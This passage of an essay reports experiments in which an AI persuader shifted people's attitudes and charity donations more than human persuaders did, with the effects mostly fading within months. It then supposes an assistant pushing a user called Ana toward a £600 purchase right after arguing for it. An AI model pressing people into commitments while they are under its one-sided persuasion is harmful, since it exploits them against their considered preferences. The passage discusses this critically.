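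If people had changed their minds because they had become better informed, their new opinions might have been closer to their considered preferences than their old ones. The indifference to accuracy is evidence against this. People also heard only one side, from a partner instructed to persuade them. The experiments measured attitudes before and after this pressure, and we can't tell from either rating what a person would think after hearing both sides and having time to check the claims.

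Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5–10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (not distinguishable from zero) |

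So about 14% of the AI's effect lasted. That is reassuring about a single conversation, though the lasting effect is still remarkable for a 15-minute exchange. People talk to AI assistants far more often than that, and no one in these experiments talked to a persuader every day.

The fourth experiment shows why a temporary change can still matter. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by 6.6p. Neither effect was detectable when participants had another chance to donate about four and a half months later, but the charity already had the money from the first donations.

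A helper that asks for a decision right after making its own argument could do the same to Ana. Suppose the assistant spends ten minutes on the benefits of learning an instrument and then asks whether to pay £600 for a year of lessons. She may say yes and mean it, but by spring her view may have returned to what it was before the conversation, after she has spent the money. If the assistant presents a case, it should include the reasons against and wait at least a few days before asking her to commit to anything.

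The assistant can also ask Ana how she wants to be influenced. Franklin and colleagues call what people want from the process that forms their preferences "preference-change preferences", as distinct from the preferences they end up with. Ana might be happy for the assistant to argue for the cello on a Sunday afternoon, when she can argue back, but want it to keep quiet at ten on a Tuesday night. She can decide this before she knows whether she likes playing.
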